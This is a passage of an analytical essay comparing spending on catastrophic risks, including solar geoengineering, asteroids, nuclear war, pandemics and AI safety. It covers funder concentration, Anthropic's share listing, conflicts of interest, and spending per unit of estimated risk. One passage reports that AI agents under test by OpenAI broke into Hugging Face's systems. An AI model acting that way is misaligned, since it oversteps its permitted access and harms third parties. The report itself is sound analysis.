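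A problem can have a large budget while its worst form has a small one, and comparing total budgets hides this. Pandemic budgets are similar, since only a small part of American countermeasure spending goes to engineered pathogens. People who argue that AI is neglected because "climate" gets trillions are comparing spending on AI's worst outcomes with all climate spending, including new power lines. Counting only the $100 million is the opposite mistake, because emission cuts also make the worst climate outcomes less likely.

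Even counting a generous share of spending on emission cuts toward preventing the worst outcomes does not show that work aimed directly at those outcomes has enough money. Emission cuts take decades to affect temperature, and ARIA warns that heat already locked in could push some systems past a tipping point. A warning system or a method of fast cooling might help then, but more solar farms would come too late. The best use of the next dollar depends on the marginal return on each kind of work, which neither column measures.

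### Who pays for solar geoengineering

SRM360 has traced $267 million in funding for the field from 2007 through 2025, of which donors provided $102 million, governments $87.5 million and commercial investors $77.5 million. Nearly all the commercial money went to one company, Stardust Solutions, which has raised $75 million, or 28 percent of the total.

Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust in 2023. The company is developing its own reflective particles and equipment to disperse and monitor them, and hopes to sell the system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Its first $15 million came from Awz Ventures, an investment firm with ties to defence agencies. Lowercarbon Capital, the American investor Chris Sacca's firm, led a further $60 million round in October 2025.

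Stardust has raised the $75 million but may not spend it for years. Without it, funding for the field from 2021 to 2025 averages about $28 million a year, so Stardust accounts for over a third of the $44 million average.

Counting past spending and future commitments, the largest funders after Stardust's investors are the British government ($64.2 million) and two foundations, Quadrature Climate Foundation and the Simons Foundation ($50 million each). Coefficient Giving, the biggest donor to AI safety, has provided $16.7 million. Funders have committed $154 million for 2026 and beyond, about two thirds of it from philanthropy and most of the rest from Britain. SRM360 found no evidence that fossil fuel interests fund any of this work.

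Sanborn and Sapinski, who are critics of solar geoengineering, counted at least $128 million in spending on the field from 2020 to 2025 in *Who Funds and Who Pays*, published by Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. Yearly spending rose from under $6 million to over $60 million. ARIA's grants make up more than $55 million of the 2025 figure, so that figure cannot include Stardust's large funding round that year. The study also counts ARIA's grants in 2025, whereas SRM360 assigns $49.3 million of British money to 2026 or later.

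Fewer than half of the solar geoengineering payments that Sanborn and Sapinski found have a known value. They think the real total is probably three or four times the known total, which would be $64 million to $85 million a year. Even the critics' highest estimate is a tiny fraction of climate spending.

### Whether more money means less risk

Many scientists and campaigners think solar geoengineering is itself dangerous. Sanborn and Sapinski describe the main physical worry, *termination shock*. Particles stay in the stratosphere for only about a year, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If emissions continued, carbon dioxide would keep building up. If a war or political dispute stopped the flights, the warming the particles had masked would appear much faster than it would have without intervention, leaving people and ecosystems little time to adapt. The particles could also disrupt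 monsoons, and climate models are too simple to predict every side effect.

Another danger is political, because whoever controlled the particles would have some control over other countries' weather. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage while rules lag behind. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. That is reassuring about a lone billionaire or a small state, but it does little to address Lazard's concern about major powers.

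Some critics want research on solar geoengineering to stop. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls for an end to public funding. The Heinrich Böll Foundation wants all funding to end. Sanborn and Sapinski argue that outdoor experiments cannot settle the important questions without full deployment, and that the experiments help supporters build momentum for deployment. Official bodies have mostly focused on deployment. Mathur's *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (2026) reports that the EU Council called in April 2026 for a moratorium on deployment, and that the UN Environment Programme found in September that the evidence does not support the technology as a viable response to climate change.

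Advocates reply that research is different from use. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* says better evidence could lead the world to decide against these methods, and points out that private companies are entering the field whether or not governments study it. Segall and Margetts, managers at the advocacy group Climate Hub who disclose their interest, add that a government facing a climate disaster might deploy the technology in a hurry. They want tests and rules in place first. By their count, work on governance and advocacy receives under $15 million a year worldwide.

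Surveys have found no consistent evidence that learning about solar geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions, and some people who learn about it become more supportive of cuts. But surveys measure what individuals say, and the more serious concern is what governments and oil companies would do once a cheap alternative existed.

In 2020 new international rules sharply reduced the sulphur in ships' exhaust, which had been brightening clouds and cooling the planet. Segall and Margetts describe the warming that followed as a small termination shock. It supports both sides of the debate, because it is evidence that particles cool the Earth and that the cooling stops when the emissions do.

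The case for taking such risks depends on how bad the alternative is. Segall and Margetts suppose a roughly 50 percent chance of reaching 3 degrees of warming and a 2 percent chance that this would make civilisation collapse, which together give a 1 percent chance of collapse. They say this would about double Ord's estimate of existential risk from climate change, which is 1 in 1,000. That is right if one collapse in ten would be permanent. If every collapse were permanent, the risk would be eleven times Ord's figure. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well survivors would recover, which is even less certain than the climate science.

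The objection about danger applies most strongly to money that makes deployment easier, such as Stardust's $75 million, which pays for a system that a government could buy and use. If the critics are right, that money adds to the risk, so a total for spending on the worst climate outcomes should list it separately. The objection is weakest against money for detecting deployment. The EU's €35 million is for finding out how governments could detect an intervention and trace its source, which would be useful even if the critics are right about everything else.

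## Who pays: donors and companies against government programs

Taxpayers fund most of the work against asteroids, nuclear proliferation and pandemics, through agencies whose budgets come up for a vote every year. AI safety depends far more on private money. In 2025 donors supplied about 83 percent of the narrow total, which excludes company spending, and companies also paid for their own safety teams.

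### How few donors there are

The table turns the donor totals for 2025 and the forecasts for 2026 into shares.

| Funder | Share of 2025 giving | Share of 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72% | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 11% | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 14% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6% | 2% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 5% | 6% |
| All others | 5% | 3% |

Coefficient's share falls from 2025 to 2026, but the three largest funders provide about 90 percent of the money in both years. Economists often measure concentration by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. That number rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 2.6 in 2026.

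These shares are rough. Another version of the funder table, on Manifund's website, lists $200 million in expected funding from Longview in 2026 instead of $350 million, which would raise Coefficient's share to 61 percent. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its 2025 commitments as $351 million, not the $400 million that outsiders estimated, which would lower its 2025 share to about 70 percent.

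Coefficient also directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre for research on philanthropy. Its total across all causes was over $1 billion, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If outside donors also supplied one-fifth of its AI safety funding, the couple would still account for more than half of all donations to the field.

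A research group can have several funders and still depend on a few people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory, and argues that having varied funders will help the laboratory survive changes in funding. The five include Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up together. But Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, also give to the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

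Public funding can be as concentrated as private funding. NASA pays for about three quarters of the world's planetary defense, and Coefficient gave roughly the same share of AI safety donations in 2025. The main difference is that NASA's money comes from taxes and Coefficient's comes from a few private fortunes.

### Who decides, and who checks

An American agency gets its money after the White House makes a request and Congress passes a budget. The process can be very slow. NASA's asteroid telescope will launch more than twenty years after Congress ordered the search. But each stage produces a public document, and congressional committees can question officials about how they spent the money.

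Coefficient Giving can decide on a grant in days. It reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. It is hurrying because it thinks AI systems powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan.

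The same speed means fewer people can stop a bad grant. Coefficient says it would rather have impact than move money, and that it expects to keep rejecting even good proposals. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because none of them can make the organisation account for its mistakes. There is also little record to judge yet, since Coefficient made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026.

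In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, argued that philanthropy is well suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument behind them but would not win a majority vote or attract paying customers. This argument fits the welfare of farmed shrimp, another of Coefficient's causes, better than it fits AI. The National cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", so politicians who wanted to spend more on AI safety would probably have voters on their side. Berger's other argument, that governments move too slowly, is stronger.

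Companies answer to even fewer outsiders. Their managers set safety budgets in private. The companies give little to independent researchers through the AI Safety Fund, which has had just over $10 million since late 2023, some of it from philanthropists.

### When the payer changes its mind

The FTX Future Fund supplied roughly 27 percent of the donor money identified for AI safety in 2022. When FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. The lawyers handling the bankruptcy later tried to recover money already paid to some recipients.

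The field survived the collapse of FTX because its largest donor, Coefficient, had nothing to do with FTX. Losing Coefficient would be harder to survive. The other donors gave about $154 million in 2025 and would have had to give 3.6 times as much to replace Coefficient's funding.

Governments can also stop paying abruptly. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, and within months closed USAID, the agency that delivered much of it, even though Congress had funded its programmes. USAID's work included detecting disease outbreaks abroad. Berger told Smith that the agency had room for improvement but that some of its excellent work had been "catastrophically cut".

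USAID's case shows that a law doesn't guarantee funding, but most public programmes that protect against catastrophes have fared better. Congress rejected most of the White House's proposed cuts to NASA's science budget for 2026, and the nonproliferation account shrank by only about 1 percent. An American programme usually loses its money only if the president and Congress both want that, or if the president acts alone and the courts and Congress let him. Nobody had similar power to block the loss of donations when FTX failed.

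### Giving that depends on AI share prices

In September 2026 Berger predicted that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. Berger used an estimate of about $370 billion in new charitable assets from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, and assumed that donors would spend a tenth of that each year. The $40 billion includes giving to every cause, from global health to animal welfare.

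Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, connects this forecast to the independent scrutiny of AI companies, which Stan argues is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is an attack in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the attack, including Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. Redwood's existing money came mainly from an older fortune, so the argument describes future funding better than present funding.

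PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled how much of the new wealth might reach AI safety. The model includes only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. It estimates when each could turn shares into cash, how much they would pay out, and what part would go to AI safety. In the central case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays flat until 2035. But the field could spend only $0.92 billion well in 2028, and about $20 billion would be left unspent by 2032.

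PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast and warns that both sources depend on the same kind of event. One of its assumptions is already out of date, because Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than the model assumes the whole field could absorb in 2028. However, grantees will spend some of that money over several years.

The result is also very sensitive to share prices. The model uses a value of $221.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake, while *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives about $130 billion. For a 26 percent stake, these figures imply that OpenAI is worth about $850 billion and $500 billion respectively. OpenAI had not gone public by the start of December and was struggling to raise $20 billion, according to a report mentioned in CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass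 debut opening price*.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of donations from the company and its staff. The table shows the value of each at the offer price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B | No timetable for paying out |
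| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $66B | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Pledges by the seven founders | $112B | Not legally binding; founders may have to wait a year to sell |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of Anthropic. The stake was worth about $63 billion at the stock's low of $73.85 on 25 November and $103 billion at its record of $122.18 on 3 December, which CNA reported in *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That increase of about $41 billion in eight days is more than 60 times what donors and government institutes spent on AI safety in 2025. Anthropic's board may also add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. If that rise is measured from the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next threshold is $124.50 a share.

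The fund should not be counted as future AI safety money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that safety research will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value. The fund may instead make large gifts to traditional nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, with workers harmed by AI as the main example. Anthropic's other recent commitments have a similar emphasis, including $200 million for research and action on the labour market, $150 million for a programme that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Only its $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, comes close to addressing catastrophic risk, and that is political spending.

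The employees' money is harder to predict, because thousands of people will choose their own causes. Many may put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for giving the money to charity.

### The conflict of interest

Critics of this arrangement worry that people who profit from AI will avoid funding work that could reduce those profits. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of an AI company's shares and gives $10 million to researchers who look for dangerous flaws in its models. If they find one and the share price falls by 10 percent, the foundation loses $100 million, ten times the grant. Even a foundation acting in good faith could find proposals for less threatening research a little more convincing.

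A donor can remove the conflict by selling the shares and investing elsewhere, which would also protect grantees from a crash. Anthropic's founders and most of its employees cannot do this yet. Tuna and Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. The OpenAI Foundation is more closely tied to its company, since it holds a large stake in OpenAI and can appoint its board.

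Companies' own safety teams have a more direct conflict of interest, because their employer can cut their budget or ignore a finding that would delay a product. Berger, whose organisation is popular with Anthropic's executives, told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic's structure leaves it wide freedom to judge whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic has a safeguard that most companies lack, a trust with independent trustees that can elect a majority of its board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. But the trust does not run the company day to day, and its trustees do not act as outside auditors of safety research.

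The usual reply is that nobody else can do the work, because only the companies have the newest models and the computing needed to study them, and they employ many of the people who understand them. Redwood could investigate OpenAI's agents because OpenAI gave it access. Berger says government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. The reply is convincing about models, since no grant can buy an outsider access to an unreleased system without the company's consent. It is less convincing about people, because Coefficient now pays for higher salaries and encourages employees of AI companies to leave and start their own safety projects.

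Researchers outside the AI companies can also receive computing, though the donors tend to be other firms with a stake in AI. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to AI safety researchers in Britain. The work involves Oxford University, University College London and Imperial College, and covers the safety of AI agents, the security of openly available models and defences against real threats, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

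Nvidia's pledge averages $50 million a year, more than half of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. Nvidia is offering computing capacity rather than cash, and has yet to settle terms with the British cloud companies that would provide it. It sells chips to the companies whose products these researchers will examine. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Nvidia also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. The computing would be just as useful to a university, but these ties give researchers good reason to want a written promise that Nvidia cannot withdraw it over an unwelcome result.

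### Whether governments are taking over

Government funding is falling behind private giving. The British, American and European bodies provided about 17 percent of the narrow total without companies in 2025. If donors give what the forecasts suggest, that share will fall to about 5 percent in 2026, mainly because of growth in private giving. The extra £120 million that Britain announced for its institute in October is less than half of what Coefficient committed in August.

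Government budgets, however, don't include the money that regulators can make companies spend on testing. Asteroid defense has no comparable companies to regulate. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, expected the EU's AI Office to become the first regulator with binding power over the most advanced models in August 2026. If the office uses that power, its 40 safety staff could influence far more spending than their salaries cost.

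The United States has mostly left managing AI risk to companies. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an agreement that encourages internal controls, an external auditor and an independent oversight committee. The White House called it morally binding, but no law enforces it, and Trump opposes regulation that he thinks would help China. The proposed budget increase to $28 million would give the American testing centre more expertise but no power over companies.

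Berger hopes donors can train experts whom regulators will later hire. So far, some experts have instead moved from government to donor-funded work. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. The grant is twice the institute's annual budget. A government that wants to keep such people will have to compete with offers on that scale.

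## Spending set beside estimates of risk

A simple way to compare budgets with risks is to divide a year's spending on each danger by the chance that the disaster happens that year. If Ord's estimate of AI risk is right, asteroid defense receives nearly 400 times as much money per unit of risk as AI safety. Counting AI safety spending differently changes that figure by a factor of about five, while using someone else's estimate of AI risk can change it by a factor of thousands.

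### Where the probabilities come from

Chevalier puts the chance of an asteroid impact that might bring down civilisation at 1 in 700,000 a year, a figure she took from a NASA planning document. The frequency of impacts is close to a measurement because it comes mainly from counting, but whether civilisation would collapse is a judgement.

No nuclear war has broken out in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb, in 1949. If the risk had been 4 percent a year, the chance of going that long without a nuclear war would have been only about 4 percent, so the true risk was probably lower. The record is too short to narrow the estimate much further, because 77 years without a nuclear war would be unsurprising whether the risk was 1 percent a year or 1 in 100,000.

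Humanity's long survival puts a tight limit on the extinction risk from natural diseases. If that risk were 1 in 50,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly smaller. The same argument doesn't work for engineered pathogens because they are too new.

AI has no record of this kind, and estimates of its risk rest on judgement alone. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

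### Ord and the forecasting tournament

Ord's 2020 estimates are the most widely quoted, and they are his own considered judgements. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. The participants gave their own odds, then joined teams, argued and revised their answers.

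FRI gave prizes for good written arguments. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it also paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000.

The table uses a comparison that Hadshar published with FRI. The tournament figures are medians for superforecasters.

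| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters. The AI experts' median estimates were 3 percent for extinction from AI and 12 percent for a catastrophe. The experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 percent, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure.

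Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think it is about five times as likely to cause extinction and half as likely to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar writes that the two sources agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on the size of the risks, but the table doesn't support this for AI. They are furthest apart on engineered pathogens, where Ord's figure is 330 times higher.

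Part of the gap between Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' comes from their definitions. Some participants argued that AI was unlikely to cause extinction because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. That is a good argument against extinction but not against a permanent loss of human control, which Ord also counts as an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters might have given a higher figure if they had been asked Ord's question.

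Selection may have raised the experts' risk estimates. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and more than half of the experts dropped out, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.088 percent. They may have been better forecasters, or they may have known one another's views, since superforecasters are a small group who often talk to each other.

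The wording of a question can matter even more. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in X"), their answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for a percentage. An FRI employee commented that the wording probably had less effect on people who had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on the experts.

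### What has changed since 2022

The participants made their last forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT, and FRI has not updated them. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and both underestimated AI progress.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who took part gave a median probability of 0.225 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100, but 1 percent if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. If AGI now looks more likely than it did in 2022, these answers imply a higher overall risk, which is a reason to raise the superforecasters' AI figure.

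FRI has since started a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, its median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and its median superforecaster 70 percent, that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). These figures are not comparable with the 2.13 percent above because their threshold is much lower. The same is true of the estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

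The largest surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts, which asks how likely they think human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" is. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the latest round. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so the results are already old for a fast-moving subject.

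AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10 percent replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. The survey probably also underrepresented people at the leading companies, who publish less at those venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that attention to speculative disasters distracts from the harm AI already does. This complaint is about priorities and doesn't dispute the estimates. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tells critics of the method that misunderstandings have made the survey look less robust than it is.

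It is unclear how much being skilled at building AI helps people judge its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Experts also disagree widely. The middle 90 percent of answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

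Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. This adds almost no evidence about the size of the risk. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published estimates, and nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. People who have often read that experts say 10 percent may also be repeating that figure.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from under 0.01 percent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who works on giving AI systems human values, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

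Some published risk estimates also depend on a condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that 38 percent of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. To get an overall risk from such an answer, one has to multiply it by the chance that such AI arrives.

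### Spending divided by risk

To compare estimates that cover different periods, one has to convert them to annual figures. If the danger is the same every year, a chance P over T years equals an annual chance of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Ord's estimate of 10 percent over a century becomes about 0.1 percent a year, or 1 in 1,000. The danger from AI probably won't be the same every year, but an average is enough for a rough comparison.

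The calculation for asteroids and AI takes three steps:

1. NASA spent about $300 million on planetary defense in 2025. Divided by a risk of 1 in 700,000, that is $210 trillion per unit of probability.
2. Donors gave about $0.55 billion to AI safety in 2025. Divided by 0.1 percent, that is $0.55 trillion.
3. The first result is about 380 times the second.

At the same rate, the world would spend $210 trillion in a year on a disaster that was certain to happen that year. That is more than the world's annual output.

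The table does the same for the other dangers, using Ord's estimates for all of them except asteroids.

| Danger | Spending in 2025 | Annual risk | Spending per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | $2.4B | 1 in 100,000 | $240T |
| Asteroids | $0.3B | 1 in 700,000 | $210T |
| Extreme climate change | $0.1B | 1 in 100,000 | $10T |
| Engineered pandemics | $0.94B | 1 in 3,000 | $2.8T |
| AI | $0.55B | 1 in 1,000 | $0.55T |

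Each figure covers only part of the spending on its risk. The nuclear figure is the US nonproliferation account, the climate figure covers only direct work on the worst outcomes, and the pandemic figure is US spending on listed agents that could be used in a deliberate attack. The AI figure leaves out spending by governments and companies.

The asteroid row uses a looser standard than the others because it counts a collapse from which civilisation might recover. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million per century, which would bring spending to $30,000 trillion per unit of risk, about 55,000 times the figure for AI. Chevalier's 1 in 700,000 gives a smaller and therefore more cautious estimate of the gap.

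### How low AI risk would have to be

Spending per unit of risk would be equal for AI and asteroids if the risk from AI were about 1 in 380,000 a year ($0.55 billion divided by $210 trillion), or roughly 0.026 percent over a century. If AI is more dangerous than that, it receives less money relative to its risk than asteroids do.

The next table shows how many times more money per unit of risk asteroid defense receives than work on AI risk, for several estimates of that risk. One column counts only donors' money as spending on AI risk. The other uses the broad total of $2.8 billion, most of which is a guess at what the companies spend. A multiple below 1 means work on AI risk receives more per unit of risk.

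| Estimate of AI risk | Annual risk | Multiple, donors only | Multiple, broad total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% in ten years | over 1 in 95 | over 4,000 | over 790 |
| Ord, 10% in a century | 1 in 1,000 | 380 | 75 |
| Tournament AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 150 | 29 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 19 | 3.7 |
| Top fifth of superforecasters, 0.088% by 2100 | 1 in 89,000 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
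| LeCun, under 0.01%, read as a century | under 1 in 1,000,000 | under 0.4 | under 0.1 |

The AI Impacts median estimate of 10 percent has no end date, so it doesn't fit in any single row of the table. Spread over a century, it matches Ord's estimate, and over thirty years it gives a multiple of about 1,300.

When AI spending includes only donors' money, asteroids receive more relative to their risk than AI does on every estimate except LeCun's. Chevalier similarly observes that asteroid risk falls within the range of odds individual experts give for AI. With the broad total, AI also receives slightly more relative to its risk than asteroids do on the most sceptical superforecasters' estimates. The gap is also shrinking. If donors give the $1.78 billion forecast for 2026 and planetary defense gets about $341 million, the asteroid lead on Ord's estimates falls from 380 times to about 130 times.

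### Which rankings survive

Using the superforecasters' estimates changes the order of the other dangers. This table omits climate change because the comparison has no figure for it. The tournament grouped asteroids with other natural dangers, so the asteroid figures are minimums.

| Danger | Spending per unit of extinction risk | Spending per unit of catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | $730T | $9.1T |
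| Asteroids | at least $540T | at least $47T |
| Nuclear war | $250T | $4.6T |
| AI | $11T | $2.0T |

When the dangers are ranked by spending relative to risk, engineered pandemics are second-lowest on Ord's estimates but highest on the superforecasters' odds of extinction. Nuclear war is highest on Ord's estimates but second-lowest when the measure is the death of a tenth of humanity. Whether society seems to overspend on one of these dangers relative to another therefore depends mostly on whose odds one believes.

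AI ranks last under all three sets of odds if only donors' money counts, and adding the government institutes, which raises its total to $656 million, does not change that. Under the broad total, AI spending divided by the odds of catastrophe rises to $10 trillion, above the figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But a fair comparison would also count pandemic spending broadly. Dividing the full American countermeasure budget of $6.7 billion by the superforecasters' odds for all biological catastrophes gives about $29 trillion. AI would then rank below pandemics but still above nuclear war, so the order of AI and nuclear war depends on how much the companies spend and what counts as a catastrophe.

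### Averages and the next dollar

These ratios are averages over all the money spent and leave out what it achieved, so they can make a successful programme look wasteful. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved the asteroid risk, from 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 1.4 million. Using the remaining risk instead of the original would double the ratio to $420 trillion, only because the programme had worked. Forecasts of AI risk usually already allow for future safety work, and some tournament participants gave the growth of AI safety research as a reason for their lower odds.

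Nor does a low ratio prove that more money would help, and nothing in the arithmetic says the ratios should be equal.

FRI asked the tournament's participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, and then the time of 100 new researchers. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share each time, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one from AI. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that money to nuclear war and the second largest to AI.

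Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall. They answered in 2022, when identified donations to AI safety came to about $117 million, roughly a fifth of the 2025 total. The best projects of 2022 may have been funded since, so the same people might divide the next $10,000 differently today.

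## Whether spending should be proportional to risk

By most published estimates, AI safety receives less money per unit of risk than asteroid defense. This difference is a reason to move money only if spending should be proportional to risk, which follows from the economic rule for dividing a budget only under special conditions.

### The belief-consistency letter

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee argues for spending in proportion to risk. The open letter asks policymakers to make the budget for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, consistent with the military budget. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military, and Lee puts AI safety spending at $0.1 billion, 8,000 times less. Lee argues that a government that accepts those budgets must also believe the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller.

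Lee assumes that the danger the military guards against is no worse than an 8 percent chance that a catastrophe kills one person in ten by 2100. Dividing 8 percent by 8,000 gives 0.001 percent for AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of such an AI catastrophe at 2.1 percent and the AI experts put it at 12 percent. Lee adds that even sceptics would struggle to defend 0.001 percent. Anyone who thinks there is a 0.05 percent chance that further study would convince them the risk is 2 percent must already put the risk at 0.001 percent or more, because 0.05 percent of 2 percent is 0.001 percent.

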